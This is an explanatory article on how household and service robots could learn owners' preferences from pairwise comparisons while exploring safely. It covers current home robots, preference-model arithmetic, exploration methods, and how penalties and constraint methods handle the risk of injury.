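# Safe exploration for household and service robots that learn from their owners' preferences

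## How a home robot learns from its owner's comparisons

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing harm. It arises for household robots because they work among people, pets and breakable property, and because some of what they should do depends on their owners' tastes, such as whether to bring the tea quickly or keep well away from the sofa. A robot can learn these tastes by doing a task in two ways and recording which one its owner liked better, but both attempts involve moving a heavy machine, and nobody can be sure how an untried movement will turn out.

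A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under its own control to do useful work in a home. The wider term "service robot" also covers machines that do such work for people in hotels, shops, hospitals and care homes, but not the arms that weld and paint in factories. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as a household robot, but a washing machine does not, because it stays in one place and works behind a closed door. Safe exploration matters most for robots that have arms and move about the house, because they can carry things past people.

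### Home robots in late 2026

The main example is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists it at 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) and 66 pounds (30 kg). It can carry 55 pounds and walks at 1.4 metres per second, an adult's ordinary walking pace. A soft polymer lattice covers its body, and its hands can sense touch and control their force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

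According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers preordered 10,000 NEOs, a full year's production, in the five days after the launch on 28 October 2025. 1X promised the first deliveries for 2026 and warned that some buyers would wait longer. As of April, it was giving finished robots to its own staff first, for development and testing in homes. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes within the year.

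When NEO does not know a chore, early owners can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also helps train the robot, according to The Robot Report. Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. While it folds laundry, NEO may therefore be closer to a remote-controlled tool than to a robot in the sense defined above.

Cheaper robots also rely on people. Isaac 1, from the American company Weave Robotics, has wheels and no fingers and costs $7,999 (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the robot folds shirts and shorts by itself but needs a remote operator for long trousers, and gives autumn 2026 as the shipping date. Nori Robotics, a San Francisco startup, charges $1,688 for its A3 and planned a batch of 100 for the autumn (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for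 under $1,700*).

The Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Most of the growth in humanoids is outside the home. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the increase, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. In late November, Poultney (2026) reported in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its humanoid to reach homes in one to two years.

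### The robot that carries tea

Suppose a home robot's only job is to carry a mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the living room, past anyone who is there. The robot is controlled by a policy, which is a rule, usually a trained network, that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. The policy steers around the coffee table and keeps the mug level. How it does this depends on two settings, speed in metres per second and clearance, which is the smallest distance in metres between the robot and any person on the way. Both settings are partly matters of taste, but they also affect whether someone gets scalded.

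The owner could type in two numbers, but few people know what 0.6 metres per second looks like in their own hallway. The owner could also demonstrate the trip by steering the robot, and much research on robot learning has relied on such demonstrations. Bıyık (2022), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that these demonstrations are often poor because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to direct at once, and people have limited attention. NEO has seven degrees of freedom in each arm and 22 in each hand, so an amateur's demonstration of carrying tea would mostly reflect their difficulty with the controls.

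Choosing between two finished trips is much easier. In a comparison, a person says which of two robot behaviours was better. Bıyık also studies related tasks, such as picking the best of several motions, ranking them, or marking on a scale how much better one was.

### From a choice to a policy

Learning from comparisons runs in a loop: show two motions, record the choice, fit a reward, improve the policy, and start again.

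Suppose the robot brings the tea twice. On trip A it walks at 0.8 metres per second and passes 0.6 metres from the owner. On trip B it walks at 0.4 metres per second and stays 1.0 metre away. The owner taps A on a phone, and the software stores both motions and the choice.

The next step turns stored choices into scores. A reward model is a function fitted to comparisons that scores behaviour by how much the person would like it. Since the owner never gives a score, the software needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two motions, then

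P(owner prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the owner prefers A. When A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1 divided by 1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model allows for inconsistent choices, since an owner who likes A better by 1 point will still choose B about one time in four.

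The formula uses only the difference between two motions' rewards, so adding 10 to every motion's reward would not change its predictions. A reward of 5 means only that the owner would probably choose that motion over one with a reward of 4. Because the scale has no natural zero, a motion with a positive reward may still be bad or unsafe.

Fitting the model means adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the choices the owner made. Let the tea robot's reward be one weight times speed plus another weight times clearance, with both weights starting at zero. The model then gives trip A, which the owner chose, a 50% chance. A standard fitting method changes each weight by the product of three numbers: a step size, the probability the model gave to the rejected option, and the chosen motion's speed or clearance minus the rejected motion's. With a step size of 5, the weight on speed becomes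 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. The weight on clearance becomes −1.0, because trip A had 0.4 metres less clearance. For the same pair of trips, the model now gives A a 69% chance.

The negative weight on clearance is a problem because it implies that the owner likes the robot to come close, when the owner may only have wanted the tea sooner. Trip A was both faster and closer, so one answer cannot show which the owner preferred. A better second question would keep speed at 0.8 metres per second and vary only the clearance, 0.6 metres against 1.0. If the owner picks the wider clearance, which the model had given only a 40% chance, the same arithmetic shows that this one answer moves the weight on clearance from −1.0 to about 0.2.

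So the choice of question matters a great deal, especially because each answer gives little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and at most 0.29 bits if the model can already predict the answer with 95% confidence. A comparison gives one verdict on two entire motions, whereas a demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment. Bıyık's remedy is active learning, in which software picks the pair of motions whose comparison should provide the most information. This is awkward for the tea robot because the most informative pair may well include a trip unlike any it has made before.

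Next, training software adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher under the reward model, commonly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. With weights of 1.0 on speed and 0.2 on clearance, the score keeps rising with speed. Training will therefore push the policy towards the fastest pace the legs allow, which for a robot built like NEO is 1.4 metres per second at a walk. The owner's answers don't support that pace, because the owner saw the robot move only at 0.4 and 0.8 metres per second. A more flexible reward model could have a peak at some comfortable speed, but it would need more answers to find it.

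Repeating the loop corrects this sort of mistake. The robot makes a trip at 1.4 metres per second, the owner prefers the slower trip, and the next fit lowers the weight on speed. But by then the robot has hurried past somebody with a mug of hot tea. Making the fast trip is an example of exploration, which means trying behaviour with an uncertain result in order to learn from it.

Engineers can guard against such a trip with a constraint, a condition on behaviour that they keep separate from the reward. A hard limit is a constraint that no amount of reward or preference may outweigh. For example, a hard cap of 0.8 metres per second near people holds even if the owner picks the faster trip every time. A soft penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward, so a robot whose owner prefers speed strongly enough will still exceed 0.8 metres per second. NEO's makers have promised something close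 to a hard limit that owners can set themselves, in the form of "no go" zones, which The Robot Report describes as parts of the home that the robot will never enter.

### Where the learning happens

The learning loop can run in different places, and where it runs determines who is nearby when the robot tries something new. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, distinguishes two timescales. In a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts while its policy stays fixed. In a slow loop of hours to months, a person or an automated process changes the policy. Learning, as discussed here, happens in the slow loop, so a robot that swerves around a dog is using what it has already learned.

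**Before sale.** All the makers train their robots before shipping them, and 1X has described its method in detail. NEO's controller uses a world model, a simulator learned from recorded data that predicts what follows from an action. 1X (2026) took a large video-generating network trained on web video and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. Given an instruction and a camera image, the network generates a video of NEO doing the task, and a second network works out the movements that would produce that video. In January 2026 the first network needed 11 seconds to generate five seconds of motion, so the plan could not account for a child who ran in during that time. 1X also listed pouring among the tasks that remained hard, so the tea robot would still need to improve at it after sale.

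Annotators accepted or rejected generated videos of NEO according to whether the physics was plausible, the task got done and the motion suited NEO's body. 1X used these verdicts to evaluate the model. The annotators judged competence and were not asked whether a particular owner would like the motion. Paid testers could also compare a robot's tea-carrying trips in a laboratory, but the robot would then learn the testers' taste in speed and clearance instead of its owner's.

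In **offline learning from home recordings**, the robot records its ordinary work, the maker trains a new version of the policy on its own computers, and the new version arrives as a software update. 1X says that it trains NEO this way. Its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, states that data from real-world tasks goes into building NEO's base intelligence and that owners can opt out. A company spokesperson told Szkutak (2026), in *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, that a NEO does not learn a new task on the spot. Its video goes back to the shared model, and the improved model goes out to all the robots. Because the model is shared, such an update makes NEO better for everybody but does little to fit it to one household.

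Owners' comparisons would work well with recorded trips. The owner could watch clips of two trips from the past week and pick one, and the robot would not have to make any extra trips. But the recordings contain only what the old policy did, so they cannot show whether the owner would like something it never tried. The updated policy will also move the robot differently when it is first used in the home.

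**Learning live in the home** means that the robot makes new trials where it works and changes its policy there. 1X comes close to claiming this in its publicity. *Artificial Intelligence*, the company's summary of its models, says that NEO learns "from every interaction", and the January announcement looked forward to a "flywheel" in which NEO's own experience would drive exploration and improvement. But 1X reported no result from learning in a customer's home, and the spokesperson described offline learning. Ghoshal describes the Nori A3 as a robot that learns tasks and that users can customise. This brings the teaching into the home, but teaching a robot a chore is different from choosing between two ways of doing it. Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid systems still run on policies that engineers trained offline and then froze.

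No maker of these robots appears to have documented a product that asks its owner to compare two motions and retrains itself on the answer. The parts exist, and researchers have tested the whole process on robots in laboratories; Bıyık's experiments range from home robotics to leg exoskeletons. If a maker added this process to the tea robot, the robot would sometimes have to take a faster or closer path than its current policy favours, just to find out whether the owner likes it. Guests and children in its way would not have been asked.

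## What it takes for a robot to explore by moving

A robot explores physically when it experiments by moving its real body, as the tea robot does when it takes a faster path just to find out whether its owner likes it. Exploring in a learned simulator is not physical, so it cannot scald anyone. Some exploration in the real world is not physical either. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes Sota, a robot that gives directions in a shopping mall and tries out different ways of speaking to visitors. A badly chosen sentence may annoy a shopper, but it won't cause a physical injury.

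### Exploration, slips and unfamiliar rooms

A robot can also spill tea without exploring. Suppose it walks its usual route at the usual 0.4 metres per second, one foot slips, and the mug tips over. This is an execution error, because the robot was trying to produce a familiar result and its body failed to carry out the movement.

Other failures happen because the surroundings are unfamiliar. Bıyık had 15 people teach a real Fetch robot to reach for a goal without hitting a block. Each person taught it in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In one test the block was closer to the robot than it had been in training, and some of the versions taught by demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal. The software had learned a penalty for going near the block that was larger than the reward for reaching the goal. The versions taught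 partly by comparisons had this problem much less often. Nobody got hurt, because the arm stayed still, but a mismatch like this between training and test could just as easily make a robot take too many risks.

Exploration calls for different remedies from slips and mistakes in unfamiliar rooms. Better balance control prevents slips, and more varied training helps with unfamiliar rooms. Because the robot could repeat a familiar trip instead of exploring, its maker can forbid an exploratory trial, postpone it or move it to an empty room.

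Some accidents involve both an execution error and exploration. If the robot tries walking at 1.4 metres per second for the first time and slips on a rug, the slip is an execution error, but the robot was only walking at that speed because it was exploring. It is reasonable to attribute the harm to exploration unless it would probably have happened on the robot's usual trip too.

### How the software picks the next trial

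The simplest method is random variation. The software adds small random changes to the policy's commands, or occasionally hands control to a policy that moves at random. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a random policy in this way with a robot arm that learned from comparisons. The chance that the random policy took over fell with the square root of the number of attempts, so at the hundredth attempt it was a tenth of what it was at the first. In simulation, this addition alone raised the final success rate from 24.8% to 73.6%. But a tea robot could not use random movement in this form, because random commands are as likely to swing the mug towards the sofa as away from it.

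Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes the variation depend on what the software has already learned. The software assigns a probability to each reward the owner might have. For each trial, it draws one reward at random according to these probabilities, and the robot acts as if that reward were correct. Suppose the owner's answers so far give a 60% chance that the owner likes 0.6 metres per second best, 30% for 0.8 and 10% for 1.4. The robot will make one trip in ten, on average, at 1.4 metres per second. If later answers go against that speed, its probability falls and the fast trips become rarer.

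*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to comparisons. Its algorithm draws two guesses from the belief, each covering what the person wants and how the world responds to actions. It works out the best policy for each guess, runs both, asks the person which behaviour was better and updates the belief. With two draws per question, the chance that the tea robot's next question includes a trip at 1.4 metres per second rises from 10% to 19%.

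Agnihotri and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on image generation, where a bad trial hurts nobody. Their measure of success, simple regret, measures only how far the final policy falls short of the best possible one. A robot that spilled tea 50 times while learning a perfect policy would score as well as one that learned it without spilling any.

Bıyık's active learning picks the most informative pair, as measured by mutual information:

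information from a question = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the owner's reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the software cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when the owner would find it hard to choose. A good question is easy for the owner to answer but hard for the software to predict. In Bıyık's studies, which included 12 people working with the physical Fetch robot, participants found these questions easier than those from an older selection rule that ignored the second term.

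For the tea robot, this rule favours comparing trips at very different speeds. Suppose the software considers it equally likely that the owner's reward rises or falls by 5 for every extra metre per second. Trips at 0.8 and 1.4 metres per second then differ in reward by 3, so the owner will pick the one that fits their taste 95% of the time, and the question yields about 0.7 bits. Trips at 0.8 and 0.9 metres per second differ by only 0.5, so the owner will pick the better-fitting one just 62% of the time, and the question yields about 0.04 bits. The first question, which includes the most dangerous trip, is about 17 times as informative.

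Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, applied the same rule to a task much like the tea robot's: a simulated arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. A teacher's demonstrations may show clearly how to treat the laptop but not how close to come to the person. The software detects this gap and discards what it had inferred about that distance. It then queries the teacher about pairs of motions that differ in that distance and indicates what to watch for. In simulation, discarding the bad inference improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked.

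Once the software has discarded its inference, it treats a preference for close passes as no less likely than one for distant passes, so it looks for contrasting distances to find out which the owner prefers. Merker and colleagues had the software choose from motions computed beforehand. An engineer could do the same for the tea robot and delete every motion that passes too close before the software chooses.

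Bıyık also subtracts a penalty from each question's information and stops asking when no question's information exceeds its penalty. In the thesis, the penalty reflects burdens on the person, such as the time an answer takes. A maker could add the risk of injury, but an informative enough question could still outweigh it. *CRED* (2026) reviews other selection rules, such as picking the pair with the most uncertain reward predictions, but uncertainty about reward doesn't measure danger either.

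### How much movement recent systems needed

A robot does not always have to make a new movement to ask a new question. Wu and colleagues' software picked pairs of motions from those the robot had already recorded, though the robot had to move a great deal to record them.

One arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. Each episode, or attempt, had 50 steps of about one second, and the hand moved at most 2 centimetres per step. After every ten episodes, the software requested 20 comparisons. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, answered them by judging which images showed more progress on the task, so the answers did not reflect any person's preferences. Learning to open the drawer took 18,200 steps, or 364 episodes. With a five-second pause after each episode, that comes to about five and a half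 hours, in which the hand could have travelled up to 364 metres.

The main danger Wu and colleagues describe is unsafe contact, such as the arm shoving a handle too hard. To reduce it, they confined the arm to a safe region and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever something blocked a commanded movement. The penalty discourages shoving only after the arm has already done it once. The safe region protects people only while they stay out of it, but the researchers put the objects back by hand between episodes, so somebody reached into the workspace hundreds of times, presumably while the arm was paused.

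In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used human judgments to train a Franka arm to lay a table, move toast with a spatula, fold shorts and put a cube in a chosen bowl. Annotators watched videos of two attempts side by side and chose the better one on each of several qualities, such as speed, smoothness or damage. For the toast task, they named the qualities themselves and came up with 41 different labels. A reward model learned from these choices to score each quality, and the policy trained on the scores. The arm then ran the new policy, and the annotators compared the new recordings. The researchers added no deliberate exploration, so the attempts varied only because the policy changed and the objects started in different places.

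| Robot and task | Attempts | Pairs compared | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile ALOHA, open a drawer | 364 | 720 | not reported |
| Mobile ALOHA, open a window | 332 | 660 | not reported |
| Mobile ALOHA, push a ball | 252 | 500 | not reported |
| Franka, lay a table | 270 | 325 | 94% |
| Franka, plate toast | 128 | 295 | 70% |
| Franka, fold shorts | 130 | 239 | 55% |
| Franka, put a cube in a chosen bowl | 400 | 250 | 81% |

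The Franka arm averaged 75% over its four tasks, compared with 37% for the best alternative method. It needed fewer attempts on the toast and shorts tasks partly because it started from more than 130 human demonstrations of each. The cube task had no demonstrations and took the most attempts.

The annotators judged recordings, so they did not have to be near the arm. Torne and colleagues do not report who was near it, and they describe no safeguards. Damage appears only as one of the qualities the annotators compared. The finished policy receives a target score for damage along with targets for speed and smoothness, so the person who sets the targets can trade one for another. The scores did make a difference, since policies that learned only from success and failure often dropped the plates.

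In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), robots practised without people. Eight stations, each with two arms, worked on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. At each station a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, launched attempts, studied the logs and rewrote the training code. Programs judged from cameras and force readings whether each attempt had succeeded, so people didn't have to compare attempts. Other programs put the objects back. People had helped to build these programs beforehand, for instance by recording a few minutes of successes and failures.

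The agents reached 99% success. Using eight stations instead of one cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But eight stations running for two hours make 16 station-hours, compared with about five for a single station, so using eight may have involved more movement in total, even though each robot stood idle for more of the time.

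A robot that left its safe region failed the attempt immediately. The software also capped the gripper's force, so that a bad contact ended in a stall rather than a damaging push. These hard limits let the stations run unattended. But Xiao and colleagues set the force cap to protect the grippers, parts and fixtures, so it may not be safe for a child's finger.

Their definition of success is also generous by household standards, because an attempt could include up to eight retries, and a robot that drops a mug of tea cannot try again with that mug. If eight tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on each one only 44% of the time would still finish 99% of its attempts.

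In other experiments a person stands by to take over, but stepping in can slow the learning. Under the rules in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator responds to a severe deviation by letting the robot explore on its own, within safety boundaries, until time runs out. The operator takes over only after five failed attempts in a row, and then completes the next one. An owner would be unlikely to wait that long if the robot were tilting a mug over the sofa. Some robots, such as exoskeletons, cannot keep people at a distance because they explore while someone is wearing them.

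### The risk over hundreds of trials

These were laboratory experiments, but their size gives an idea of the risk in a home. At 20 comparisons per ten episodes, 720 comparisons mean 360 episodes. If each episode has the same chance p of harming someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance p of harming someone in a single trial is 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over the 360 trials it takes to learn one task, the robot would have about a 30% chance of harming someone (1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). If all 10,000 NEOs that customers preordered learned a task this way, someone would be harmed in about 3,000 homes. To lower the chance in one home to 1%, p would have to be about 1 in 36,000.

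Completing all 360 episodes without harming anyone would be limited evidence that the robot is safe. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which 360 harmless episodes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.8%, or about 1 in 120, so this record cannot rule out a robot that harms someone once in every 150 episodes. To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, the robot would need 2,995 episodes without harm, which would take about two years at four mugs of tea a day.

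A record of safe trips is even weaker evidence when the robot is exploring, because the trips differ. A trip at 1.4 metres per second is riskier than one at 0.6, so a hundred safe slow trips are little evidence that the first fast one will be safe. The policy also changes after each round of comparisons, so the early trips came from a policy the robot no longer uses.

But learning an owner's taste should take far fewer trials than learning a task from scratch. The tea robot can already carry tea and has only two settings to adjust. Bıyık's participants gave 15 comparisons each. If every comparison needed two new trips, the robot would make 30 trips, and at a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per trip, the total chance of harm would be about 3%. Comparing trips the robot has already recorded would lower that chance further.

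### Why a home has no reset

All these experiments depended on resets, which means returning the scene to its starting state before each new trial. *CRONOS* (2026) tests robot learning when resets are rare. Success peaked right after each reset and then declined as the objects scattered. Once some were out of reach, the robot could no longer earn any reward, and a person had to step in. The robot can learn to put objects back itself, but it can get stuck while practising that too.

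*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) summarises several ways to train robots with fewer resets. In one, researchers combined tasks that can undo one another and trained a robotic hand for more than 60 hours without human help. Other methods abort an attempt when the software predicts that it will become irreversible, or call for help once the robot is stuck. According to *UniIntervene* (2026), such methods typically judge recovery by whether the robot can return to a state where it can continue. That standard is sensible for a laboratory bench, but in a home the robot may be able to continue after causing damage that disrupts the household.

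A spill comes closest to having a reset. With some time and patience, the owner can mop the floor and refill the mug, and the robot can make another trip. Until then, the robot and everyone else must cross a wet floor. Cleaning up also can't undo a burn if the tea landed on somebody's arm.

When a robot breaks an heirloom vase, the family loses something that money cannot replace. The robot, however, can still use the room once the owner sweeps up the pieces, and can move around slightly more easily with one fewer obstacle. Aborting the attempt in time would save the vase, but the software would have to predict the accident without ever having seen that vase fall.

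A frightened child is the hardest case because nothing in the room has changed. Suppose the robot hurries past and the child screams, but the mug stays level. A program that compares camera images from before and after would classify the scene as fully restored. The episode would also count as harmless in the arithmetic above, unless somebody had decided beforehand that fright is a harm. But the next trial starts with a child who may bolt whenever the robot comes in, perhaps straight across its path, which makes a collision more likely.

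## What comparisons reveal about danger

Comparisons carry some information about danger. For example, an owner whose child has just screamed at a hurrying robot will probably pick the slower trip in the next comparison. But a safety limit also has to hold on trips that nobody has compared, including trips where the robot could deliver tea faster by breaking it.

### The price of a near miss

Suppose the tea robot's reward model counts near misses, meaning moments when the robot comes within 0.3 metres of somebody while carrying the mug. Fitting the model to the owner's choices gives

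reward = 5 × speed − 4 × near misses

A trip at 0.4 metres per second with no near miss scores 2. A trip at 0.8 metres per second with one near miss scores 0, so the model gives an 88% chance that the owner prefers the slower trip. But a trip at 1.4 metres per second with one near miss scores 3. If the robot must slow to 0.4 metres per second to avoid near misses in a busy room, training will favour the fast trip, even though it includes a near miss.

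This happens because a single reward model puts everything on one scale. Here, the penalty for one near miss cancels the reward for an extra 0.8 metres per second of speed, so any larger gain in speed outweighs it. Raising the penalty from 4 to 6 raises that threshold to 1.2 metres per second, which the robot's gain in speed still exceeds.

A penalty works like a hard limit only if it exceeds everything else the robot could gain. Speed can add at most 7 points (5 × 1.4), so a penalty of 8 would rank every trip without a near miss above every trip with one. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a general version. They divide each person's reward into a personal part and a shared penalty K for every unsafe step, which they say would ideally be infinite. If the personal part adds or subtracts at most M points per step, two motions of L steps can differ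 by at most 2LM points in personal reward. When K is larger than 2LM, everyone prefers every safe motion to every unsafe one, and a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks them the same way. The required penalty grows with the length of the motion, so with M = 1 it must exceed 40 for a motion of 20 steps and 400 for one of 200 steps.

Comparisons provide little information about the size of a large penalty. Suppose the owner compares two trips at the same speed, one of which includes a near miss. If the penalty for a near miss is 8, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the owner will pick the trip with the near miss about once in 3,000 comparisons. If the penalty is 16, the prediction is about once in 9 million. An owner who answers 30 such questions will almost certainly give the same 30 answers with either penalty.

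If the owner never picks the near miss, a larger penalty always fits the answers slightly better. The fitted penalty then keeps growing until something in the software stops it, such as the cap that Merker and colleagues place on the overall size of the weights. So the final penalty depends on a programmer's setting as well as on the owner's answers. The software could learn more by offering near misses with larger and larger gains in speed, but the robot would have to perform them with a person in the room.

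In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) try to recover how much better or worse one option is than another by asking people directly. In their example, a robot crosses a grid where grey squares are fine, orange squares are bad and red squares are slightly worse. Even when a person has compared every pair of routes, the standard model fails to show that the grey route is far better than the other two. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore have the person sort motions into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and state how far apart the groups are. In simulation, their method inferred the severity of different violations more accurately than earlier methods. But the person has to supply these gaps, and each violation still subtracts a finite number of points.

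### Dangers missing from the answers

An owner can't express a dislike of an accident that never appears in a comparison. Data from robots contain few accidents, because failures are expensive to collect and researchers often filter them out. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how this affects three reward models that score videos of robots. They checked the scores against human judgments of real robot attempts. The models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time for tasks that involved using a tool. Guessing would give 50%.

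In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models still gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some missed the plate, but two of the models' scores kept rising during the spill. Tian and colleagues explain that such models reward signs of progress, which usually accompany success in their training data. A reward model for a robot carrying tea could make the same mistake, since the mug gets closer to the sofa even when tea is spilling.

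These three models did not learn from one owner's comparisons, but a careful home robot would leave the same gap in its owner's data. Merker and colleagues faced this problem when designing a study with human participants. Running arbitrary motions on a real arm would have been unsafe without a filter, but a filter would have limited participants to seeing acceptable motions, so the team showed them simulated motions instead.

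Tian and colleagues want researchers to collect and share recordings of bad behaviour. When they added videos of real failures to one model's instructions, its rankings moved closer to people's. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses bad examples more directly, learning to score how undesirable an action is by contrasting a few recordings of unsafe behaviour with a large mixed collection. In simulated tasks, it outperformed the best alternative on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. This approach suits driving, where people run red lights often enough to supply examples. Nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of robots scalding people, and it would be wrong to create one by experiment.

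The robot also learns nothing from a comparison about a feature that is the same in both trips. Under the fitting method described earlier, each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two trips. If the mug was half full every time, a weight on fullness would still be at its starting value of zero after a hundred comparisons. The robot would then carry a brimming mug as fast as a half-full one.

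Other dangers are missing from the comparisons because nobody asked the people who face them. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, a single reward model ranks all motions exactly as that group does. They also trained reward models on simulated groups, one of which contributed ten times as much data as the others. The models still scored safe motions above unsafe ones, but they overrated that group's favourite motions. In a home, the owner may supply every comparison. A guest who hates robots passing close behind the sofa then has no influence unless the owner answers with that guest in mind. This is one reason to doubt that owners should set such limits alone.

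The owner may also misjudge the danger. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that relying on preferences can be fatal when the user cannot reliably judge safety. Its method learns preferences only among safe behaviours, even where the user's preferences conflict with the safety requirements. This protects the safety requirements from the owner's mistakes, but somebody must first define which behaviours are safe.

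### Separate questions about safety

A maker can ask about danger and taste separately, rather than try to infer both from one answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for a chatbot in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

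A reward model was fitted to judgments of helpfulness and a cost model to judgments of harm. Unlike the reward model, the cost model has a meaningful zero, because training uses the safety labels to push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Judging helpfulness and harm separately also made annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

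Dai and colleagues then trained the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost at or below zero. They used a multiplier, which sets how many points of reward the software subtracts for each point of cost. The multiplier rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. At any moment this is a soft penalty, but the software keeps adjusting its size to meet the limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Fixed penalties, which the researchers tried at seven sizes, gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harm.

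Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero, but this was hard to train for, so they limited the average cost instead. A robot can meet that limit and still injure someone. If 99 trips each have a cost of −1 and one trip that scalds somebody has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

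A robot's owner could give more precise feedback by marking the part of a trip that went wrong. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method for this called RLSF. An evaluator watches a whole motion, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, and safe otherwise. The software gives every moment its segment's label, and treats a situation as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

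Suppose the tea robot passes the bookcase in ten segments, and in six of them it goes on to brush past somebody on the sofa. The software will wrongly treat passing the bookcase as unsafe. It cannot mistake an unsafe moment for a safe one if the labels are correct, because an unsafe moment never appears in a safe segment. A policy that stays within the learned limit therefore also stays within the real one, provided that the labels cover every situation it meets. The labels won't cover every situation in a home, because people and furniture move about.

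Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF only in simulation, with labels supplied by a script that had access to the true costs. In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, the method earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best policy trained on the true costs. With a cost limit of 40, its average cost was 35.1 in one navigation task and 41.3, slightly over the limit, in another. To reduce labeling, the software requests labels only for motions that contain enough unfamiliar situations, but in one experiment it still made about 1,950 queries. In the navigation and pushing tasks, where contact with small obstacles was brief, the script had to label every moment separately. At ten moments a second, a one-minute tea trip would need 600 labels.

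### Why the usual model underestimates costs

Asking separate questions doesn't fully solve the problem if the software fits the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this model suits rankings but not costs. A limit on average cost depends on the size of each cost, but comparisons mainly show which costs are larger.

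If a policy produces ten trips, nine with a true cost of 0 and one with a true cost of 100, its average cost is 10. If the software learns a cost of 5 for the bad trip, it still ranks all ten correctly, but the average it calculates is 0.5. With a limit of 5 on the average, the policy is unsafe, but the learned costs make it appear safe.

According to Li and colleagues, a few motions often have very high costs, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to have another accident soon after. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetrical spread of costs, without this long tail, so it underestimates the average.

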